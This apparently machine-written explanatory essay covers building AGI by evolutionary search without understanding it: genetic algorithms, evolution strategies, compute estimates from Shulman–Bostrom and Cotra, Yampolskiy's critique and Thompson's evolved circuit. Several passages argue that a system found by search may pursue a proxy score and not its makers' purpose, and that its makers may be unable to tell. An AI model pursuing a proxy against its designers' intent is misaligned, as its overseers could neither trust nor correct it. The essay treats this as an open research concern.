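# Building AGI by brute-force search or artificial evolution without understanding it, and how selection can change the system's values

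## Building a system by search instead of by design

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that would match or exceed human performance in virtually every intellectual domain. One way to build it would be to work out how intelligence operates and write a program that works the same way. Another would be to write a much simpler program that generates candidate systems, tests them and keeps the ones that score best, and run it on enough computers for long enough. Developers using this second approach would need a way to recognise a good result, but would not need to understand how it works. The usual precedent is biological evolution, which produced human brains without a designer. Computer scientists have imitated it in software since the late 1950s.

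A programmer who designs a routine to sort numbers has a reason for each step, but someone who searches for one only has to check that each number in the output is larger than the one before. John Holland (1992) used this example in *Genetic Algorithms* to explain how researchers could breed programs whose structure nobody fully understands. Brute-force search strictly means trying every candidate, but it can also mean trying very many candidates instead of working out a design.

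### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly makes altered copies of candidates and keeps the ones that score higher. Holland's genetic algorithm is one example.

Suppose a developer wants a robot to clean eight rooms. Each candidate plan is a string of eight bits, one per room, where 1 means the robot enters the room and 0 means it passes by. The developer cannot measure dirt but has a sensor on every door, so a plan's score is the number of doors the robot opens. The score that decides which plans survive is called the fitness function. The designer's purpose is what the people running the search want, which here is clean rooms. Door openings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in that matches this purpose only as long as the robot cleans every room it enters.

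The program starts with a population of four random plans, A to D, and scores them. Their average is 2.5.

| Plan | Bits | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11101000 | 4 | stays, becomes a parent |
| B | 01000011 | 3 | stays, becomes a parent |
| C | 00010000 | 1 | drops out |
| D | 10000100 | 2 | drops out |
| E | 11110011 | 6 | new: front of A, back of B, one mutation |
| F | 01001000 | 2 | new: front of B, back of A |

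In the selection step, the program keeps the two best plans, A and B. It then copies them with variation. It cuts both after the fourth bit and swaps the tails, which Holland calls crossover. One child, 11100011, scores 5, more than either parent, while the other gets the two weaker halves and scores 2. The program then flips a random bit, in this case the fourth bit of the better child, which raises its score to 6. The children replace C and D, the average score rises to 3.75, and the cycle starts again.

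The flipped bit brought back room four, which crossing A and B could not have done, because only C had entered that room and C had dropped out. Only D had entered room six, so that room can return only through another mutation. Holland describes mutation as insurance against a uniform population that can evolve no further. He gives a rate of about one symbol in 10,000. At that rate, two eight-bit children would mutate about once in 600 generations, so the mutation in this example was lucky.

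### What each method takes from a trial

Exhaustive enumeration makes the least use of each trial's result. Turing (1950) illustrated it with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone counting up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try, and can't use the thirty failures to decide where to look next. The developer needs a finite list of candidates and a way to test whether each one is a solution, but the list can be too long to test. There are only 256 cleaning plans, but in an experiment that Holland recounts, Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest encoded strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, here a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, as strings of 64 bits. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 such strings, and a computer testing a billion a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

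Axelrod and Forrest used a genetic algorithm instead. From a small random collection it quickly reached "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. It then found a better strategy, which exploited opponents who keep cooperating with a player that betrays them. A genetic algorithm compares scores across the population and produces its next candidates from those that score better. For this to help, the developer must find an encoding in which a changed copy still does something and good parts still work well when combined with different ones. Holland notes that random edits to the text of an ordinary program mostly produce text that isn't a program at all. The order of the bits also matters, because only one of the five possible cuts in a six-bit string separates the first two bits, while all five separate the first from the last.

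Evolution strategies apply the same idea to lists of numbers, which suits neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, or weights. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, tested at OpenAI, the program adds random noise to the weights, runs each altered network, and receives a single number for each run. It then shifts the weights towards the noise that did well:

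new θ = θ + α × (F₁ε₁ + … + Fₙεₙ) / (nσ)

Here θ stands for the weights, ε for a random direction, σ for the size of the noise, F for a score, n for the number of trials and α for the step size. In a simple example, a single weight starts at 2 and its score is −(θ − 5)², a formula the program does not have. With σ at 1, the program tries 3, which scores −4, and 1, which scores −16. Multiplying each score by its direction and adding the results gives (−4)(1) + (−16)(−1) = 12, and dividing by 2 gives 6. This is positive, so the weight should rise, and a step size of 0.1 moves it to 2 + (0.1)(6) = 2.6.

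Gradient descent gets the same 6 without the two trials, because calculus gives the slope of that formula at 2 as −2(2 − 5). (Strictly, the term means going down an error; climbing a score is the same operation with the sign reversed.) In a large network, backpropagation works back from the score and computes the slope for every weight in one run. The developer must be able to differentiate every operation between the weights and the score. When that isn't possible, the developer can still use black-box methods. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a score that depended on how a model's direct answer related to its separate answer to a question about that answer. Evolution strategies could optimise this score where gradients were unavailable.

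Methods that don't use gradients usually need more data. Salimans and colleagues needed three to ten times as much to match a gradient-based method on most of their Atari games, though they saved about two thirds of the computation. The starting point also matters a great deal. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adjusted billions of weights with only 30 variants per step, but they began with language models that gradient descent had already trained. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from scratch, found that this required large populations, and used up to 1,048,576 variants. They also proved that, with small enough noise, the update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows, so at that scale the two methods differ mainly in how they obtain the gradient.

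### Why trained neural networks count as search

Neural networks trained by gradient descent are products of search, but not of evolution, because gradient descent keeps no population of competing variants. Engineers write the network's architecture, the score and the training procedure. The procedure then sets the weights, and nobody chooses them or works out beforehand what mechanism they will form. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrows a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah to say that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

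Search can do a small or large share of a system's design. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an outer algorithm, which people write, from the inner algorithm that it finds. When the outer algorithm only tunes a few settings, people remain the designers. At the other extreme, the outer algorithm is the "lead designer", and people look at the inner algorithm without knowing how it works. The essay considers that extreme an unlikely route to AGI because people invented every well-known learning algorithm. It argues that automated design suits things that are horribly complicated but need little compute to run, such as image classifiers. People are better suited to designing learning algorithms, it argues, because these need a lot of compute to run and rest on simple principles.

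This is a serious objection to evolving a mind from scratch, but a much weaker one to search in general, because even a fully understood learning algorithm fills a network with content that nobody wrote. According to the essay, either route would probably lead to very difficult problems with the system's goals.

### What the developer still supplies

All of these methods require people to choose the space of candidates, the environment for testing them, the way to score them, and the rule for stopping.

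Whether a search works can depend on the space of candidates. On some Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that randomly altered networks tended to take one action whatever was on the screen, so there was little to select between. Changing how the networks normalised their inputs made the variants behave differently from one another, and the search then matched gradient-based methods on most games. The people who made this change understood neural networks, even though they had not designed the players.

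Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that an engineer can replace the natural environment with an abstract one that rewards reasoning in particular. They also observe that scoring is typically the most computationally demanding part of an evolutionary algorithm, and that scoring a candidate mind plausibly means simulating its development, learning and thought. The score need not be smooth, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) states that it must at least assign a value to every candidate. Such a score can still leave much of a candidate's behavior unspecified. In a simulated walking task, Salimans and colleagues obtained some figures that walked sideways or backwards.

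Stopping rules are often crude. The search for 81 ends at the first success and Qiu and colleagues' procedure ends after a set number of rounds, so neither rule involves asking how the winner works.

### From the child machine to the evolutionary argument

Turing estimated that a program able to pass for a person in conversation might need about a billion binary digits, which would take sixty people fifty years to write at his own pace. To save time, he proposed writing a simple "child machine" and educating it. Since nobody could expect a good child machine at the first attempt, the experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter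 who traces a weakness to its cause can think of a change that would fix it. A search conducted without understanding would not have this advantage.

Turing also noted that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments receives no more information than the total number given. Evolution strategies face much the same limit, because each trial yields one score.

The first attempts at evolution in software did poorly. Holland blamed their reliance on mutation, and by the mid-1960s he had built the genetic algorithm around crossover. But his diagnosis doesn't hold in every case. Qiu and colleagues cite later work in which a genetic algorithm that used only mutation gave encouraging results on neural networks with up to about four million weights.

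The roboticist Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, turned the idea into an argument about hardware. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, but searching in stages can reduce the number of trials. Twenty parts with ten options each allow 10^20 combinations, but if the parts can be split into four groups of five and each group tested separately, the search needs only 400,000 trials plus the work of fitting the groups together. Moravec thought evolution had built up from molecules to cells to animals in this way. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," and held that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed but computers were too weak to run them.

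His adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the field's existing ideas would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He suspected that the computers of the day would be sufficient if programmed well enough. Their dispute over whether AI lacked computing power or ideas has not been fully settled.

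The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument its standard form. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without forethought, so people should be able to produce AI, and much faster, by using their intelligence. He named artificial evolution as one route, alongside brain emulation, machine learning and direct programming, and doubted only that direct programming would succeed. He allowed that evolution might have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. Shulman and Bostrom then separated two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that evolution's success shows intelligence is not too hard a problem for engineers, whatever method they use. The second is that genetic algorithms on fast enough computers could repeat evolution's success, which depends on how much computation is required.

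There are three claims here, and each could be true without the others. The first, which Moravec and Chalmers defended in different ways, is that search could be sufficient for general intelligence. The second is that a system found this way may not share its makers' purpose, since selection acts on a score that may be only a proxy for it. The third is that the makers may be unable to tell whether the system shares their purpose. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He had reason for caution even about prediction, because he had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Turing had at least written that program, whereas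 the makers of a system found by search can inspect its weights but have no design to compare them with.

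## How much computation could replace understanding

The computing power a developer would need to repeat evolution's success by search alone depends on how much searching evolution did and whether that much searching would usually succeed. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the amount in 2012, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a simpler estimate in 2020. Cotra's estimate was about 10^41 arithmetic operations, some 200 trillion times as many as in the largest AI training run with a public estimate.

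### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

Shulman and Bostrom set the argument out with three premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much search as natural selection carried out among our ancestors.

If all three hold, people will before long be able to produce human-level intelligence by running genetic algorithms.

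The first premise is well established. The second needs more care, because evolution could have produced human intelligence even if it was very unlikely to. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possible worlds. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce minds like ours. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever does. A developer who copied evolution's methods in the second world would almost certainly fail, even with as much computation as evolution used on Earth. The third premise is about hardware, and most published estimates concern it.

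### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

The natural evidence for the second premise is that evolution produced intelligence on Earth, the one planet anybody has studied closely. But however rare intelligence is, everyone who asks the question will find that it evolved on their own planet. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* explains it by comparing intelligence with sonar. Bat sonar is fair evidence that sonar isn't extremely hard to evolve, because people could have found themselves on a planet without it. Intelligence is different because people could only have found themselves on a planet where it evolved.

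How much evidence remains depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were drawn at random from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved civilisations. The self-indication assumption adds that they should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to show the difference between self-sampling and self-indication. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in those rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Under self-sampling, heads is therefore a hundred times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Under self-indication, tails starts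 out a hundred times as likely because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels that advantage, so heads and tails are equally likely.

Under self-sampling, a civilisation can't use the fact that it evolved as evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, since every civilisation would observe this in either world. Under self-indication, the same fact is overwhelming evidence for the easy world, which contains 10^1000 times as many civilisations and so becomes 10^1000 times as likely relative to the hard one. Even if all other evidence favoured the hard world by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted self-indication should still be almost certain of the easy one. Because humans arrived late in the Earth's history and see no aliens, the rule favours intelligence that evolves fairly often, though not necessarily on every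 planet. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from so little data. The same rule would also make a person certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, provided they gave the idea any chance at all. These implications are a reason to doubt self-indication, so it matters how well the second premise does without it.

The argument from evolution does moderately well, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, in our own line. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago, and one crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube, without training.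 Such convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability, suggests that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain did not take astronomical luck.

This evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and the lucky step may have been the evolution of neurons or of some feature of the early nervous system that made it easy to extend. Eyes likewise developed in many lineages, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Shulman also does not rule out a hard step between crows and humans. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, though this may be because the first to reach it takes over the niche.

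The timing of evolution also suggests how many unlikely steps led to intelligence. Intelligence may have required several hard steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. If so, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n, so planets that succeed tend to succeed late. The Earth should be habitable for about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, so humans appeared after roughly 80% of the time had passed. Shulman and Bostrom report a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that with seven hard steps, 0.8^7 or 21% of successful planets would finish this early. With a hundred steps, the share would be about one in five billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the calculation doesn't limit how hard any one step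 was.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not severely weaken the second premise. This seems right for evolution from worms to apes. The origin of neurons could still have been a fluke, but developers who already have working artificial neurons may not need to repeat it.

### Rebuilding the 2012 estimate

The third premise requires an estimate of how much search evolution did. A program that scores candidate minds has to run them, so Shulman and Bostrom base their estimate on the number of neurons. They leave out evolution before nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago, because they think an engineer using electronic computers would not need to reinvent the chemistry of cells.

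The estimate of all animal neurons starts with 10^19 insects, each given the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. The fruit fly figure is deliberately generous, because most small insects have a few thousand neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, since all the people alive before farming had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

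The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. Models that divide the neuron into many compartments cost another thousand to ten thousand times as much, or about 10^10 operations. At the other extreme, models that treat groups of neurons as units can be a hundred to a thousand times cheaper than the simple model, which brings the cost down to between one and ten operations. Finally, fitting a billion years into one year means running everything 10^9 times faster than life:

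speed needed = neurons × operations per neuron per second × speed-up

- cheapest model: 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34 operations per second
- most detailed model: 10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^44 operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small, apparently by mistake. A figure of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with only one operation every 17 minutes, far fewer than in any model they list.

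The fastest computer of the time, Japan's K computer, managed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, it would take 100 years to get from the K computer's speed to the printed lower figure, 120 years to reach the corrected one, and nearly 190 to reach the upper figure. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a century of such progress would not be enough, and the corrected figure supports this better than their printed one.

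### Cotra's evolution anchor

The figures above are the speeds a machine would need to finish in a year, while Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, which a developer could spread over any length of time. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range corresponds to totals between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations.

Cotra wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so she estimated it from several biological quantities, called anchors, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes as "intuitively compelling guesses". The lowest anchor, with a median of about 10^27 operations, comes from the computation one human brain does over a lifetime, and the highest comes from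 evolution.

Ajeya Cotra assumes that the typical ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a very small worm, because it was probably tiny for most of evolutionary history (quoted in Sempere, 2022, *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*). *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists the inputs: 10^4 operations per second for each worm, 10^21 animals alive at any time, and about a billion years, which Cotra rounds to 10^16 seconds.

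total = 10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

A billion years is closer to 3 × 10^16 seconds, which would make the total 3 × 10^41, the lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both calculations assume the world's animals perform 10^25 operations per second. One counts 10^25 neurons at one operation each, and the other counts 10^21 worms at 10^4 each. If brains only work because of details that the models using the least computation leave out, both totals are far too low. Ahuja and Schmidt note that estimates for a single human brain run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

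Cotra meant the evolution anchor as an upper bound. If human search methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, developers should need no more computation than evolution used, and may need much less. She gave the anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. Holden Karnofsky defends the whole method on similar grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

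### Waiting for faster computers

The largest AI training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's language model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Unpublished runs may be larger. At the rate Cotra assumes, all the animals alive at a typical moment would have done as much computing as Grok 4's training in 50 seconds. Reaching 10^41 operations would take 2 × 10^14 times as much computing as that training run. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold every year, developers would reach 10^41 in about 20 years, since 5^20 is roughly 10^14.

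Growth is unlikely to continue at that pace for so long, because cheaper hardware could account for only a small part of it. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. After 20 years, each dollar would buy 256 times as much computation, and spending would still have to grow by a factor of about 8 × 10^11. If a run on the scale of Grok 4 cost only $100 million, the run 20 years later would cost 8 × 10^19 dollars, several hundred thousand times the yearly output of the world economy.

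Cotra's own forecast was much more cautious. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, she capped spending on a training run at 1% of US output and assumed that better algorithms could eventually cut the evolution-based estimate of the computation needed by a factor of 100,000. Even then, the evolution anchor alone did not give a 50% chance of an affordable run until around 2090.

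### What the same computation buys by enumeration

These estimates are for evolutionary search, which builds on earlier successes. Strict brute force would achieve almost nothing with 10^41 operations, even if each trial took only one operation, which is far fewer than is realistic. There are 2^n possible programs of n bits, and 2^136 is about 9 × 10^40. The operations would therefore be just enough to try every program of about 136 bits, the length of 17 characters of ordinary text. Each additional bit would double the number of operations needed.

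Realistic trials would reduce the number of programs that could be tested, because the developer has to let a program run, and perhaps learn, to find out whether it is intelligent. If each trial took a year at 10^15 operations per second, a common middle estimate for a human brain, the budget would cover only about 3 × 10^18 trials, enough to test every 61-bit program. Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a person might need a billion bits.

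Evolution can't have worked by trying every possibility either. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Each position in a DNA sequence can hold one of four letters, so even 10^40 creatures could try every possible sequence only up to a length of 66 letters. The human genome has about three billion. Natural selection could still find working genomes because a slightly altered copy of a working genome often works too. A developer who relies on evolutionary search is assuming that the same is true of artificial minds.

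### Savings a developer could make

Natural selection does not specifically favor intelligence, so a developer who selects for it could avoid much of evolution's waste. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds. Selection often works against intelligence, because bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it can use what it has learned. Much of the remaining selection drives competition unrelated to thinking, such as that between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. A developer could test reasoning directly, with a graded series of tests, and might judge a candidate without simulating its whole life.

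Shulman and Bostrom say that all this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This range is too wide to be much of a constraint. Starting from 10^34 operations per second, a reduction of 5 orders leaves 10^29, far beyond any existing computer, while a reduction of 25 leaves 10^9, which a phone exceeds. Nobody has evolved a mind with that little computation, so nobody yet knows how to achieve the largest reduction. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the reductions would be enough for the argument to succeed.

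Gradient descent could save a lot of computation. For a network with ten billion weights, measuring each slope separately would take at least ten billion trials, while backpropagation needs only one run. But evolution strategies are much more efficient than measuring each slope separately. In the Atari tests by Salimans and colleagues, they usually needed no more than ten times as much data as training with backpropagation. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn still considered evolutionary algorithms inefficient enough to cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3%.

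Most of these savings depend on knowing something about intelligence. To write reasoning tests that get harder gradually, a developer needs some idea of which simple abilities lead to harder ones. To simplify the environment, the developer needs to know which features of the natural one mattered. A developer who understands less has to run more of the search, so 10^41 is closer to the computation needed by someone who knows almost nothing than to the amount needed by a well-informed engineer.

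### Costs the estimates leave out

A developer rerunning evolution would have to simulate an environment as well as brains, and Sempere objects that Cotra's total covers only the brains. The size of the omission depends on how many worlds the search needs. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate the added computation for two of Sempere's examples. Hardware that can run the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 operations per second, and running it for a billion years would add 5 × 10^27 operations. A supercomputer model of the atmosphere would add about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to Cotra's total of 10^41.

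These calculations assume that all 10^21 worms share a single simulated world, which runs on hardware built to serve one player. If every animal needed the equivalent of its own copy of Minecraft, simulating its surroundings would take 50 million times as much computation as simulating its brain, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, since animals share their surroundings but each needs its own body and senses. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out how coarse a world could be and still produce intelligence, but made little progress.

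*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further, arguing that the calculation should include every atom, not just neurons. Its reasoning is that DNA is what evolves, and an animal's thoughts affect the next generation only through its survival and reproduction, as do its heartbeat and the weather. The essay assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, and one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. The printed total is 10^70, but these factors multiply to 10^60. This is an estimate of the computation needed to copy the Earth rather than to find a mind. Shulman and Bostrom thought it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence would be the one that imitates nature most closely, and the essay doesn't show otherwise.

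The researcher Ege Erdil tried to avoid these choices by starting from energy. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he divided the energy the Earth receives in a year by the physical minimum for erasing one bit of information, then reduced the result to account for the inefficiency of real systems and for energy that evolution never used. Over a billion years this gives 10^45 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt replace the physical minimum with the efficiency of the human body and get 2 × 10^40, but I find that figure hard to reproduce. Even if a 100-watt body supports only 10^12 brain operations per second, the bottom of their range, a billion years of the Earth's energy gives about 4 × 10^43, unless most of the energy is discounted first.

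| What the estimate counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Worm-sized brains (Sempere, quoting Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Neurons, cheapest model (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | 3 × 10^41 |
| The Earth's energy, after reductions (Erdil) | 10^45 |
| Worm-sized brains, each with its own Minecraft | 5 × 10^48 |
| Neurons, most detailed model (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10^51 |
| Every atom (*Examining Evolution*, corrected) | 10^60 |

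These totals are for one planet. If Earth was lucky to produce intelligence, a developer should expect to repeat the whole search many times. Erdil estimated that this would multiply the computation needed by up to a million. He thought it likely, however, that the abilities that matter appeared within the past ten million years, in which case no correction is needed. His range relies on Hanson's model of how often civilisations arise. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, where evolution succeeds on one planet in 10^1000, no imaginable computer would be enough.

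### Yampolskiy's objection from the record

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2018) searched the literature on evolutionary programming and found no non-trivial software that had evolved from scratch and without human help. He counted software as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. The published successes, including some that their makers called competitive with human work, were optimisations of existing designs or solutions to particular problems.

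One of Yampolskiy's examples is AI Programmer, a system whose creators said it could write complete programs with minimal human guidance. The system took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and that program also contained random characters with mismatched brackets. It took 6,057,200 generations to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". Yampolskiy concedes that this was an unreviewed preprint but thinks it is typical of the field. He also quotes a literature review that found no evolved program with more than two nested loops.

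Yampolskiy considers several explanations and ends up with two. In the body of the paper, he blames a shortage of computing power, quoting an estimate that DNA copying and the other chemistry of cells amounted to about 10^50 operations over the history of life. In his conclusion, he blames the space of programs, which is vast and discrete. Most small changes to a working program break it, so selection can't improve it gradually. Faster computers will eventually solve the problem if the first explanation is right, but will make little difference if the second is. Yampolskiy says that most improvements came from using more computation, but also that longer runs bring diminishing returns, so his evidence does not decide between the two explanations.

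Later work on neural networks favours the second explanation, at least for ordinary code. Small changes to a network's weights need not break it, and Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with an evolutionary method. No programmer could write such a model's weights by hand, even in a lifetime. People designed the network and supplied the training text, so the experiment may not meet Yampolskiy's condition of no human assistance. But the result suggests that evolution in software did badly partly because researchers were using it to edit source code.

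Yampolskiy also objects that for many products, nobody knows how to write a program that scores the candidates, and this objection still applies to networks. He asks how a program could score an operating system without people using it. If people have to judge every candidate, faster computers can't make a generation shorter than the time the judging takes. The same problem would arise for a general intelligence if its makers wanted it to do more than score well on tests.

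### After deep learning

Current AI systems can hold long conversations, write working software and solve difficult mathematics problems. Developers trained them by gradient descent on data that people had produced, using a tiny fraction of 10^41 operations. The estimate for Grok 4 is below even Cotra's lowest anchor. In 2023, a public estimate for GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, was 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Cotra's calculation implies that all the animals alive at a typical moment in evolution would perform that many in two seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt already found it difficult that year to take the evolution figure seriously when so much progress had come from so little computation, and they suggested that forecasters could now rely more on trends in AI itself.

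Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that progress depends on new kinds of algorithm, so operation counts based on evolution or on the methods of 2020 are of little use to forecasters. Shulman replied that researchers tend to find good algorithms soon after the hardware to run them becomes available, in which case computation remains a reasonable guide. The success of deep learning fits both accounts, since it needed new methods and much more computing power.

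Whichever is right, the 10^41 figure is of little use for forecasting when AGI will arrive. Developers did not have to repeat evolution, and people planning for the next decade should not wait for computers that could. The figure is also a less reliable upper limit than it seems, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment and assumes that the Earth was not especially lucky to produce intelligence.

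It remains useful as a rough estimate of how much computation a search would need with very little help. Modern training runs seem to need little computation partly because they build on the results of evolution and human culture. A model that learns from books benefits from human thinking, but its operation count leaves out the work human brains did. So the small amount of computation used to train language models is no evidence that a population of random networks in a simulated world would become intelligent with a similar amount.

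A developer who starts with a trained model does not need that much computation, whether the next stage uses gradients or evolution. Human text and a well-chosen architecture replace most of it, so developers can produce a system with around 10^26 operations without understanding how the finished network works.

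## What automated search has built, and how much of it can be understood

Understanding a system can mean being able to read it, explain it or predict it. People can read a system if they can inspect every part and say what it does on its own. They can explain it if they can say why the parts together produce the result. They can predict it if they can say how it will behave in untested conditions. People may be able to read a system without being able to explain or predict it. For example, anyone with a copy of a neural network can print all its weights, but the printout doesn't show why those weights together produce the network's behavior. A system is opaque when its makers can observe what it does but can't explain its workings well enough to predict its behavior in new conditions.

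### A circuit with cells that mattered without being connected

As early as the 1990s, search produced a fully readable system that nobody could explain. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to configure a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. He wanted a circuit that would tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, putting out five volts for one and zero for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. The circuit could use only a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's cells. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves it had to time, and many people thought the task was impossible.

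Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured the hundred cells, and the population was 50. The program loaded each string into the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored it by the difference between the average output voltages for the two frequencies. The next generation consisted of the best string, unchanged, and children of high-scoring parents, with an average of 2.7 mutations per child. Running 5,000 generations took about 250,000 tests of five seconds each, or two to three weeks on a desktop computer. There are about 10^542 possible strings.

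None of the first fifty circuits could do the task. By generation 3,500 the best one looked almost perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson's earlier experiments had failed because he scored circuits only on whether the voltage was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, which gave no credit for small improvements.

Thompson could list every cell setting and every wire in the winner. To find out which cells mattered, he wrote a program that picked a cell at random, held its output at a constant value, and left it that way if the score did not fall. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of them had no wired path to the circuit's output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that such cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply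 or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. The chip's makers had designed its gates for digital logic, but the algorithm selected circuits based on how the transistors physically behaved.

Thompson had more success predicting the circuit's behaviour, but only by measuring it. It gave a steady five volts for every frequency he tried above 4.5 kHz and a steady zero below 1.6 kHz, although selection had used only two frequencies. It worked across the range of about ten degrees Celsius in which the population had evolved, but began to make errors when he heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the same string into a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population was almost perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. He could explain afterwards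 why temperature would matter, but he could not calculate from the wiring diagram where the circuit would start to fail.

### Blind changes to programs and to weights

The mutations in Thompson's experiment were blind, meaning the program chose which bits to flip without regard to the likely effect. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Real, Liang and colleagues at Google, applied blind mutation to learning algorithms. Each candidate was a short program with separate parts for setting up its memory, making a prediction and learning from the answer. The programs started empty, and mutations inserted, removed or altered single instructions drawn from basic mathematical operations. The search scored each program by its accuracy on small image-classification tasks. So few of the possible programs learn anything that the search had to test enormous numbers of candidates.

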